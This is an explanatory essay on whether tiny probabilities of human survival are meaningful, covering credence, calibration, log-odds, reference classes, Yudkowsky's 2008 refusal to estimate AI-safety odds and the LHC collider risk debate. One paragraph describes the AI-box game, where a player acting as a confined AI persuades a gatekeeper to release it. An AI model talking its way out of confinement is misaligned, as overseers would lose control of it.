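# Very small probabilities of human survival: whether they mean anything, and how rare successes can be forecast

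## Probability, odds and the choice of a reference class

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that could end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His examples include a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), nuclear war and engineered viruses. People who study these risks often estimate their probability. For AI, the usual estimate is p(doom), a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A few people put humanity's chance of survival at a fraction of one per cent, and others refuse to give any figure.

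Suppose one person says that humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving advanced AI, and another says that nobody can put a number on it. What could settle their disagreement?

Some of the disagreement may be over what the number means. It could be a conditional estimate, which assumes, for example, that somebody builds superintelligence soon and with present methods, or an overall chance of survival, which also allows for what people will choose to do. Suppose someone gives survival 1 chance in 1,000 if superintelligence arrives soon, thinks there is a 50% chance that it will, and puts survival at 95% otherwise. Their overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%. Anyone who quotes the first figure without its condition understates that overall estimate by a factor of about 475.

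### Frequency and credence

Even when both people mean the same event, they may mean different things by "probability". On the frequency account, the probability of heads is the share of heads in a run of tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that this works badly for events that happen only once. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is, and a coin never tossed has no probability of heads at all. Humanity's passage through advanced AI resembles the untossed coin, because there are no completed cases to count. Some frequentists instead defined probability as the proportion that would emerge if imaginary trials went on for ever. Applied to humanity, this would take an endless supply of Earths, and it is doubtful that there is any fact about what share of them would survive. The person who says that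 no number is possible may be using the frequency account.

The rival account treats a probability as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A credence describes what a person expects given the information they have, so in principle even an unrepeatable event can have a probability. Bostrom uses the word in this sense. He counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people at the time feared that it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

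In the classic analysis by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, bets give a credence its meaning. Your credence in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone whose credence in survival is 1 in 1,000 would pay at most a tenth of a cent for a ticket worth a dollar if humanity survives, and would sell one for a cent. Someone whose prices break the rules of probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If she pays 60 cents for a dollar ticket on rain tomorrow and 50 cents for a dollar ticket on no rain, she spends $1.10 on a pair that always returns a dollar. Credences in survival and in its opposite must therefore add up to 1. This constraint is weak, because a person who gives survival 1 chance in 1,000 and a person who gives it 999 in 1,000 can both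 satisfy it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person may have no single fair price, either because she will not bet at all or because her buying price is lower than her selling price. Suppose she would buy the survival ticket only below 5 cents and sell it only above 80. If she says "I can't give you a number", she is honestly reporting an imprecise credence, but her range still rules out a probability of 1 in 1,000.

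Ignorance alone does not justify a probability of 50% either. *The Daily Show on probability theory* (2009), a physicist's blog post, discusses a man on a television comedy programme who reasoned that a new particle collider either would or would not destroy the world, so each outcome had an even chance. An even split is the least informative assignment over two outcomes, but people who ask such questions already have a good deal of relevant knowledge and are entitled to use it when choosing a number. Assigning equal probabilities also makes the answer depend on how the outcomes are divided. If "destroyed" is split into two kinds of destruction, the chance of survival falls to a third.

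### Calibration, and the bet nobody can collect

Coherent credences can still be foolish. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that our degree of belief that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome should ideally equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration. If a well-calibrated forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on 200 days, it should rain on about 140 of them.

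A well-calibrated forecaster is not necessarily useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Scoring rules such as the Brier score measure more than calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21. An equally well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest scores 0.09.

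Checking forecasts of very small probabilities takes a very long record. Suppose someone gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to each of a thousand unrelated events, and none of them happens. If her numbers were exactly right, this would happen 37% of the time. The record is consistent with her forecasts, but also with forecasts of 1 in a million. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance that none of the events happened would fall below 5% only after about 3,000 forecasts. The Brier score does little to distinguish such forecasts. When the unlikely event does occur, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 scores 0.998 and a forecast of 1 in a million scores 0.999998.

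Human survival offers only one trial, and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach showed how little one trial can establish in *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of his book *Experience and Prediction* (1938). Suppose we forecast that a die will land on a number above 1 with probability 5/6. Rolling a 1 would not refute the forecast, since a 1 was always possible, and rolling a higher number would not prove it, since that could also happen if the true probability were 1/6. A single throw also cannot distinguish 5/6 from 3/4. Reichenbach's remedy was to treat each forecast as a wager in a long series, which can consist of throws of a die or of a person's weighty, unrepeated decisions. Someone who always backs the likelier outcome will then have the most successes in the long run. This remedy assumes that the series continues, but a wager on human survival can end it. Bostrom concludes that trial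 and error is not available for existential risks.

The scoring is lopsided as well. If humanity dies out, nobody remains to credit the pessimist, so anyone who ever marks her forecast will mark it down. Money has the same defect. Only a fool would bet on extinction, in Bostrom's words, because the winner could never collect. (During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain did place a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended.)

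Turning the bet into a loan partly solves this problem. The pessimist sells a survival ticket, taking $100 today and promising to pay a larger sum on an agreed date if humanity still exists. If her credence in survival is 1 in 1,000, she should agree to repay up to $100,000, ignoring interest. But a sensible lender would doubt that she could pay, and she might refuse the deal for reasons unrelated to her credence, such as a fear of bankruptcy if she survives. The price would reflect these factors as well as her credence. Defining her credence as the price she regards as fair, whether or not she bets, avoids these practical problems, but then outsiders must rely on her own report.

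### Odds, log-odds and bits

Percentages make important differences between very small chances hard to see. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, they are measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds.

| Chance | Odds, for : against | Log-odds in bits | Fair coin: heads in a row, roughly |
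|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 : 9 | −3.2 | 3 |
| 1% | 1 : 99 | −6.6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 : 999 | −10.0 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 : 9,999 | −13.3 | 13 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 : 999,999 | −19.9 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 : 99,999,999 | −26.6 | 27 |

The scale is convenient because evidence adds up on it. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how likely the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false. Evidence that is eight times as likely in a world that will survive as in one that will not adds 3 bits, whatever the starting probability. It raises a probability of 50% to 89%, and a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 0.8%, which most listeners would still take to mean "no chance".

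Equal steps in percentage points can differ greatly in bits. Going from 50% to 51% is a change of 0.06 bits, while going from 0.01% to 1.01% is a change of 6.7 bits. The logarithmic score, an alternative to Brier's, reflects this difference. A forecaster's penalty is 10 bits if she gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 to something that then happened, and 20 bits if she gave it 1 in a million.

A very small probability is therefore a strong claim. Someone who starts at even odds and arrives at 1 in 100 million must have evidence that halves the odds almost 27 times. A credence of zero has no finite log-odds, and no evidence can shift it by Bayes' rule. For this reason, some theorists of credence require a positive probability for anything possible.

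### One event, many classes

If coherence permits almost any number and one trial cannot test it, the obvious place to look is past cases, but the forecaster must choose which ones to compare with the new case. The chosen set is the new case's reference class, and the frequency of the outcome within that set is the base rate.

John Venn, the Victorian logician who developed the frequency account, saw that every individual belongs to indefinitely many classes. He imagined statistics showing that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis). Both statistics can be true, yet they support opposite advice about whether John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, should go there. Venn thought that a sensible adviser would trust the figure for consumptives, because the state of a man's lungs matters more to his health than his birthplace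 does. To make that choice, the adviser needs medical knowledge that the two statistics don't provide.

Reichenbach's rule was to take the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, that means tuberculous men of forty, and a careful doctor will narrow the class further with an X-ray. Narrowing the class makes predictions more accurate. If an event happens half the time in some class, a person who always bets on it is right half the time. If that class can be split into two equal subclasses, where the event has a chance of 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other, a person who bets against it in the first and on it in the second is right 75% of the time.

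The rule gives little help when the narrowest class has very few members. Suppose a traveller wants to know whether her flight on a Friday in December will be late. At her airport, 20% of all flights are late. Her airline's flights are late 12% of the time, and December Friday flights are late 35% of the time. The narrowest class, her airline's December Friday flights, has only eight members, of which three, or 37.5%, were late. One more late flight among the eight would have raised the figure to 50%.

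She could use odds to combine the larger classes. The airport's odds of a delay are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 0.55 for her airline and 2.15 for the season gives odds of about 0.30, or a 23% chance of delay. This calculation is valid only if airline and season are independent among both late and punctual flights. If her airline runs short of crews every December, 23% is far too low.

So the data leave her with 12%, 20%, 23%, 35% or 37.5%, and she needs some view about airlines to choose. A common view, which philosophers trace to Reichenbach, is that nothing can be inferred from two overlapping classes without good data on their overlap. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often still available. Forecasts of human survival face an earlier problem, because the narrowest class, civilisations that have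 built superintelligence, has no known members, and the wider classes that people propose for AI have very different base rates.

The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects those who treat probability as credence as well as frequentists. On his argument, if they ask only that credences be coherent, they need no reference class, but they have no account of why a person's credences should guide anybody's decisions, including her own. Hájek calls such positions "no-theory theories". If they require credences to fit the evidence, for instance by matching observed frequencies, they must say which frequencies, and so must choose a reference class.

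Hájek thinks that half of the problem disappears. If all probability is fundamentally conditional, a delay has no single probability. It has one given this airline and another given this season, and these do not conflict. The practical half remains, since the traveller still has to decide which condition to act on. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes this point about medicine, against a proposal to read probabilities as credences about individual patients. He replies that the hard part is deciding which objective considerations should constrain the credence. The first of our two people has the same problem, because calling her 1 in 1,000 "just my credence" does not explain why it is not 1 in 10.

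Forecasters distinguish the outside view, which starts from the base rate of similar cases, from the inside view, which starts from the details of the case at hand. The traveller takes the outside view when she looks up December delays, and the inside view when she checks whether the incoming aircraft has landed and the crew is at the gate. Most good forecasts use both, but the two views are hard to weigh against each other when the comparison cases are only loosely similar and the inside view rests on a long argument that nobody has tested.

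A very small probability of survival raises a question of meaning (what would the speaker do or pay differently if the number were ten times larger?) and a question of reference class (which past events, if any, could she have learned it from?). It also raises the question of how believing it affects the believer. Ramsey noticed that placing a bet can change the bettor's own opinions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it can also change the world, since high stakes on "I will sleep well tonight" might keep the bettor awake. Venn called forecasts that change what they describe "suicidal" prophecies. In his example, an insurance office could charge consumptive Englishmen the rate for Englishmen in Madeira only until they saw the tables. They would then all apply as consumptives and spoil both sets of figures. A forecast of human survival could also change what it describes,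 because some of the people who read it do work that could raise the odds.

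## Yudkowsky's refusal in 2008 to estimate the odds on an "impossible" problem

In October 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who had helped found a small research organisation, the Singularity Institute, published two essays about attempting things that look impossible. He was thinking mainly of the problem of Friendly AI, his name for a superintelligent AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. When people asked him how likely humanity was to survive, he said he didn't know how to answer and explained why.

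### Two senses of "impossible"

The earlier essay, *On Doing the Impossible*, separates two uses of the word "impossible". Sometimes people mean that somebody has proved, from stated axioms, that a problem has no solution, and sometimes they mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky noticed that whenever he had called a problem impossible, he had only meant the second.

He thought that a soluble problem can look impossible because people are confused about it. Someone who doesn't understand a field will fail to find a solution even if the answer is only a year's work away, so her failure doesn't show how much work remains. If she studies the field for a year or two, avoids dead ends and has enough ability, the problem may start to look merely hard. Physics, by contrast, is well understood. Physicists know roughly how stars burn, so they know that building one from scratch would be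 difficult, and they can prove that no arrangement of gears will run for ever.

Suppose that 80% of the hard problems people eventually solve looked impossible at first, as did all the ones they never solve. Learning that a problem looks impossible then multiplies the odds of a solution by 0.8, a loss of only 0.3 bits. If just one in a thousand of the solved problems had looked impossible, the loss would be about 10 bits. Yudkowsky's argument implies that the loss is small in fields where people are confused, but he didn't collect cases that would show how small.

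His main evidence was his own career. In 1998 he thought that building AI would take thirty years and an effort like the Manhattan Project, and he told a prospective funder that no team of reasonable size could do it. A year or two later, after hearing about open-source software, he decided that a small organisation could do useful preliminary work, which is how the Singularity Institute began. He at first ignored Friendly AI because it seemed impossible, and later came to see it as extremely difficult. Individual problems came to look easier, but the total work ahead grew as he moved them from his "impossible" list to his to-do list.

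This is weak evidence that such problems are soluble. Yudkowsky had not solved Friendly AI, and he called the open-source strategy, which had made AI look more manageable, "entirely wrong". A problem can evidently start to look easier because someone has misunderstood it. He also wrote that most people should stick to the possible most of the time and that those who don't can lose years of their lives, and he did not claim that persistence usually succeeds. The distinction does rule out concluding that a solution has zero probability merely because nobody sees how to solve the problem.

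### His reasons for giving no number

Later that month, in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky urged people facing such a problem to aim to solve it rather than just make a good effort, while keeping in mind every reason they can't succeed. He called building a Friendly AI impossible, meaning that he saw no way to do it. He did not want readers to talk themselves into confidence, but he also thought that expecting to fail would lower their standards.

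He then took up three questions people asked him: how likely humankind is to survive, how likely it is that anyone can build a Friendly AI, and how likely it is that he can. He ruled out a probability of zero but could not be more specific. He suggested that someone in his position "might even be justified in refusing to use probabilities".

Yudkowsky gave three separate reasons in a single sentence. He said the chance depended heavily on his own choices and on unknown unknowns, meaning considerations that nobody has thought of yet. He also said that any estimate would be "wildly unstable", so he couldn't turn his intuitive feeling into a number.

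One phrase in the essay fits badly with Yudkowsky's refusal to estimate the odds. He warned readers against deceiving themselves into adding even "one iota of credibility to your true estimate", but they can inflate an estimate only if they have one.

Yudkowsky did have a record at one task that other people had called impossible. In the AI-box game, he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk another player into letting it out. He won three games and lost two. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, these five results give a 95% probability that his success rate was between about 22% and 88%. The games also varied, with stakes rising from $10 to thousands of dollars and later opponents less sure that no AI could persuade them. He admitted that the game had never seemed impossible to him, so it provides almost no evidence about Friendly AI, and he did not derive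 a probability from it.

Unknown unknowns are a weaker reason to refuse an estimate than they seem, because they also affect forecasts people readily make. Whether a forty-year-old woman will be alive in ten years depends partly on illnesses and accidents that nobody has in mind. An insurer can still price her policy, because mortality tables include deaths from causes nobody foresaw. Forecasts of human survival have no such record, which is why unknown unknowns are hard to allow for in them. Unknown unknowns also count against extreme figures, since a person who knows she is missing important considerations should hesitate to be 99.999% sure of any outcome.

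### Can a person forecast her own choice?

Yudkowsky's appeal to his own choices resembles the thesis that a person who is deciding what to do cannot rationally assign a probability to what she will do. Philosophers call this thesis "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn argued for it in 1977, and Isaac Levi became its best-known defender.

Spohn's argument assumes that a person's credence can be inferred from the bets they will accept. A small example illustrates Wlodek Rabinowicz's reconstruction of the argument in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). Suppose Anna is choosing between staying in her job, which is worth 12 to her, and joining a research project, which is worth 10. Somebody offers her bets that she will join.

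- One bet costs 90 and pays 93, so she gains 3 if she joins. Joining is now worth 13, and she buys the bet and joins.
- Another costs 9 and pays 10, so she gains only 1. Joining would be worth 11, and she declines the bet and stays.

Anna will pay 97 cents on the dollar but not 90. An ordinary bettor whose credence was 95% would do the opposite. Her decisions depend on the net gain, which she can secure by her own action, so they reveal no fair price that could serve as her credence. (Rabinowicz notes that the argument tacitly assumes that she is certain of her own rationality.)

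Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues for the thesis differently. Anna prefers to stay when no other bets are on offer. She would therefore pay up to a full dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if she stays, because she can make sure that it pays. If that price is her credence, she is already certain that she will stay. But then she no longer regards joining as a serious possibility, so she has nothing left to decide. Levi claims that credences about one's own options are useless in deliberation, not that they are always incoherent. Anna needs to know what would follow from staying and from joining, and estimating how likely she is to do either doesn't help her judge which is better.

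Both arguments equate credence with a betting price, and the critics attack this step. Rabinowicz replies that if offering a bet changes the chance of the event, the price stops measuring the credence, but the credence may still exist. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, adds several reasons to think it does. A diner still choosing her drinks can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and very unlikely to order a shot of petrol. An academic with two job offers can become more confident that she will take one of them when the dean raises its salary by $10,000, even though she hasn't made up her mind. A person deliberating also has better evidence than onlookers, since she can notice her own leanings. And if the thesis were true, her credence would have to vanish when she began to deliberate and reappear when she finished, which would break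 the usual rule that credences change in response to evidence.

The dispute continues despite these criticisms. Katia Vavova's reply to Hájek, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), agrees with him that some arguments for the thesis are faulty but contends that he overlooks its most plausible version. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which neuroscientists control a volunteer's thoughts through a brain chip and tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She can predict the walk from what they told her, but a decision to walk would rest on her reasons for walking.

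Some of the disagreement may be about what "credence" means. The philosophers Yang Liu and Huw Price show in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019) that if credences are dispositions to bet, as Ramsey proposed, a person can have none about the choice in front of her. She can have them under a looser definition, for example by carrying a digital assistant that assigns probabilities to her actions and counting those as her own. The philosopher James Joyce rejects Levi's thesis but holds that a deliberator may rationally ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price think this is most of what the thesis's defenders wanted.

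Hájek seems right that people can have such credences, and Levi seems right that people can choose without consulting them. On either view, the thesis's bearing on Yudkowsky's refusal depends on how far it extends.

### An outcome that billions of other people affect

The thesis covers options under a person's control, which she can carry out simply by choosing them. Anna can join the project that way, but nobody can build a Friendly AI that way. Yudkowsky agreed with an imagined objector who protested that "succeed is not a primitive action". So the thesis might stop him from forecasting whether he would start work, but not from estimating his chance of success if he did.

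The thesis is also about the choice a person faces now. Rabinowicz points out that most of its defenders allow people to assign probabilities to their own later choices. Ramsey gave the example of someone who asks "Shall I be able to keep it up?" and answers by treating her future self as a separate person. Yudkowsky says that an "impossible" problem takes years of persistence, so almost all the choices on which his success depended lay in the future, and the usual form of the thesis does not apply to them.

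The thesis also doesn't stop observers from making forecasts. Yudkowsky said that he could not put a probability on his own success "or someone else's", but the thesis doesn't support the part about someone else. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the stronger claim that even full information about a free agent will not always let anyone, including an observer, predict her action. But an observer who cannot be certain what she will do may still be able to estimate how likely each action is.

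Human survival depends on what researchers, company directors, officials and voters do, and on what billions of other people will buy or tolerate. Yudkowsky does not make their decisions, so he is an observer of them. The thesis could therefore exclude only his own present choice from his forecast.

Such a gap leads to gaps in other credences. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence about where he will go, he can have none about whether she will worry, and a weaker correlation causes a similar problem. By the same reasoning, someone deciding whether to work on AI safety might have no exact credence in human survival.

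But her decision may change the odds only slightly. Suppose she thinks humanity has a 3% chance of survival if she does the work and a 2% chance if she doesn't. The overall chance must then lie between 2% and 3%, whatever probability she would give to doing the work. She would have nothing to report only if she thought her present choice could move the chance from near zero to near certainty.

The thesis seems hard to apply to humanity as a whole. People do speak of groups as having beliefs and making decisions, and a group choosing whether to survive might have no use for a forecast of its own choice. But Hájek finds the thesis especially implausible for group agents. Humanity also has no procedure for settling its future the way Anna settles on a job, and each person who asks about survival is mostly asking what other people will do.

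Levi's theory even requires some of the numbers that Yudkowsky withheld. It evaluates each option by how probable its consequences are if the agent takes it. Someone deciding whether to spend her life on Friendly AI would therefore need the 3% and the 2%, or at least a rough range for each, but she would not need a credence about her own decision. If the chance of survival depends on what Yudkowsky chooses, he has a reason to give an estimate conditional on each choice.

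### What an unstable credence is worth now

A person's estimate can be unstable because she expects to learn something that will change it, or because she gives different answers on different days without having learned anything. If she says 1% on Monday and 20% on Thursday, with no news in between, her credence is imprecise. Yudkowsky's phrase could cover both kinds of instability.

The economist John Maynard Keynes dealt with the expectation of learning in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He distinguished the probability that a body of evidence supports from the weight of that evidence, which is roughly how much of it there is. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

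Suppose one coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, and nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which might be biased to any degree in either direction. A reasonable credence that the next toss will be heads is 50% for each. If every bias was equally likely before any tosses, and each coin now lands heads ten times in a row, the credence rises to 50.05% for the well-tested coin and 92% for the untested one. The original 50% estimate for the untested coin was reasonable even though it was very unstable.

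Brian Skyrms, a philosopher of probability, used the term "resilience" for the property that the untested coin lacks. A person's credence is resilient if nothing further she might learn would change it much, so its resilience is measured by the largest change that any such fact would make. By this measure Yudkowsky's estimate had very little resilience. That is informative, but a credence must have a value before anyone can say how far it might move.

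That value can be calculated if the person can say how her credence might change. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that next year's research will raise her credence in success to 40%, and a 70% chance that it will lower it to 2%. Her credence now should be

0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.12 + 0.014 = 0.134, or 13.4%.

This is because a ticket that pays a dollar on success will be worth either 40 cents or 2 cents to her next year, and today it is worth the average of those prices, weighted by their chances. The general rule is the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. As Hájek states it, a person's credence should equal her expectation of her credences at any later time. The rule is sensible when she expects her opinion to change because she will learn something, but it is a poor guide when she expects it to change because she will be drunk.

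The figure of 13.4% doesn't show how likely her credence is to change, which matters for decisions. Suppose a project costs 20 and returns 100 if it succeeds. If her credence will stay at 13.4%, the expected return is 13.4, so the project is not worth starting. But suppose she can wait for next year's research, which has a 30% chance of raising her credence to 40%. If it does, she would start the project, with an expected gain of 40 − 20 = 20. Otherwise she would drop it. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.30 × 20, or 6. Two people who both say 13.4% can have good reason to act differently, so a person whose credence is unstable should say so when reporting it.

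Yudkowsky could object that he had no figures like 30% or 40% to put into the calculation. This is a better defence than instability, and researchers who study imprecise probabilities take it seriously. They represent a person's opinion as a set of probabilities, all consistent with what she believes. Levi himself allowed credences to be indeterminate. If she can say only that the chance of good news is between 10% and 50%, but keeps the 40% and the 2%, her credence in success ranges from 5.8% to 21%. If those two figures are vague too, the range is wider.

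A range of probabilities can be too wide to be useful. Suppose she admits every probability strictly between 0 and 1 and updates each by Bayes' rule. Evidence that is eight times as likely if the project will succeed as if it will fail raises each one, but the full set still runs from just above 0 to just below 1. She could study the problem for years without narrowing her opinion. Yudkowsky can't have held this position, because he thought that further understanding would change how likely a solution looked.

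How narrow the range has to be depends on the decision. If someone would work on Friendly AI at any chance of success above 1 in 10,000, a range from 0.1% to 20% is enough for her to decide to start. A donor who would fund the work only at a chance above 5% couldn't decide from that range, and would have reason to press for a better answer.

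## The particle collider of 2008 and the meaning of one in a billion

In 2008, CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that it would destroy the Earth, and physicists assured the public that it would not. The dispute produced a simple formula that accounts for the chance that a confident argument is wrong. The formula applies equally well to confident predictions of human extinction.

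### Collisions that had already happened

CERN asked five physicists to review the danger. Their report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), covers several imagined disasters. In one, a microscopic black hole swallows the planet. In another, a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter, turns every atomic nucleus it meets into more of itself.

Their main argument concerned cosmic rays, particles from space that often hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce. By their figures, over 3 × 10²² such particles have struck the Earth since it formed, while each of the LHC's two main detectors would see about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth and about 10³¹ across the visible universe, and the Earth and the stars still exist.

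The comparison with cosmic rays is imperfect because anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light and might pass harmlessly through the Earth, while a collider's beams meet head-on and could create something slow enough to stay. For black holes, the physicists addressed this difference with a series of arguments, each covering the case in which the previous one failed. Theory implies that a tiny black hole would decay at once. If it didn't, it would probably carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would long ago have trapped billions like it. If it were both stable and neutral, very dense stars would have trapped its cosmic-ray counterparts, and any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars. The review concluded that black holes presented "no conceivable danger".

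The 2008 safety review gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five reviewers, mentioned a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

Physicists had already published low risk estimates for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) reasoned that cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on in space. If these collisions made slow strangelets, some would end up inside newly forming stars and blow them up, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. The chance of a dangerous strangelet must therefore be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year,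 which puts the annual risk below 2 in a billion. They concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years.

The physicist Adrian Kent thought they had misread their own result. Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the figure is an upper bound, and the true risk may well be zero. But anyone who relies on the bound alone must be willing to proceed even if the risk is that high. At that level, 500 million years of operation would carry a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Even the planned ten years would carry a risk of 2 in 100 million. Multiplied by 6 billion people, that is 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would license an experiment certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". After Kent's criticisms, a second team of physicists withdrew its claim that bounds of this kind were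 reassuring enough on their own, and rested its case on theory.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Kent's calculation assumes that the bound is correct. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers what follows if it might be wrong. When a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The reader wants the overall chance of disaster, which also takes into account the possibility that the argument is unsound.

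The step from one to the other is short. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so a disaster must happen in one of two ways that exclude each other: with a sound argument or with an unsound one. The probability of "sound argument and disaster" is the probability that the argument is sound times the probability of disaster if it is. The same goes for the unsound case, and adding the two gives

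P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose the report looks so good that a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The chance that the report is sound and disaster happens anyway is about one in a billion, while the chance that it is flawed and disaster happens is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

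Doubt about the report raises its figure of one in a billion, because almost any probability the reader falls back on will be higher. If the figure were 40%, it would be fair to object that a mistake could just as easily have made it too high as too low. By the same reasoning, as Ord and colleagues note, doubt lowers an extremely high probability.

"Probing the Improbable" uses several kinds of error to gauge how often scientific work goes wrong. About 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database had been retracted, and a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. The strangelet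 bound for RHIC took about thirty steps to derive, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error in the derivation.

Correct arithmetic doesn't help if the model leaves something out. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 4–8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The background theory can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was warming it.

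The RHIC safety case relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed this flaw in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years.

Given this evidence, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 looks modest. The evidence is much less informative about the other input, the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound, because a bad argument for safety can still have a true conclusion. Most rounding errors in a medical journal don't change the paper's conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the RHIC argument, they obtained a bound of one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original.

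Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody has much idea how likely disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed, so they worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought somebody should argue for such a low figure before relying on it, and that the existing safety report should not be considered final.

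They also applied their reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right. The average is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Yudkowsky's objection to invented inputs

Yudkowsky had heard the argument at a conference on global catastrophic risks, where the speaker gave each of the two inputs a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, he accepted the reasoning that physicists can be wrong and that nobody can be sure what would happen then, but he rejected the numbers. The speaker hadn't calculated either figure from anything, and Yudkowsky thought that multiplying them made a guess look like a result. "Numbers should come from numbers", he wrote. People who turn a gut feeling into "one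 in a thousand" have no reason to expect such things to happen one time in a thousand.

His other complaint was that the calculation misled people about what could change the decision. It implied that physicists could lower the probability with more analysis and then switch the machine on. But anyone who objects that an analysis could be wrong, with unknown consequences, can raise the same objection to every later analysis, so no physics paper could ever remove the worry. He suspected that the speaker's side would have produced the same figures whatever the physicists had published, and he put the probability of this at 75%. He would rather have debated the general rule of banning experiments whenever their safety arguments are less than certain, because people discussing a rule think of more past cases and more of its consequences.

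Ord and colleagues have a good answer to the point about further papers. If a second argument for safety is independent of the first, both have to fail before the doubt matters. Two such arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, have a 1 in a million chance of both being flawed. The three fallback arguments about black holes work this way, since each one matters only if those before it have failed.

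This answer holds only to the extent that the arguments are independent. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both rest on the same mistaken physics, further work within that physics can't bring the doubt below 1 in 10,000. Kent made a similar point about RHIC, where the astronomical bounds relied on some theoretical assumptions and could be wrong if those assumptions were. Yudkowsky was therefore right that further papers can't remove the worry, though they can reduce it a great deal.

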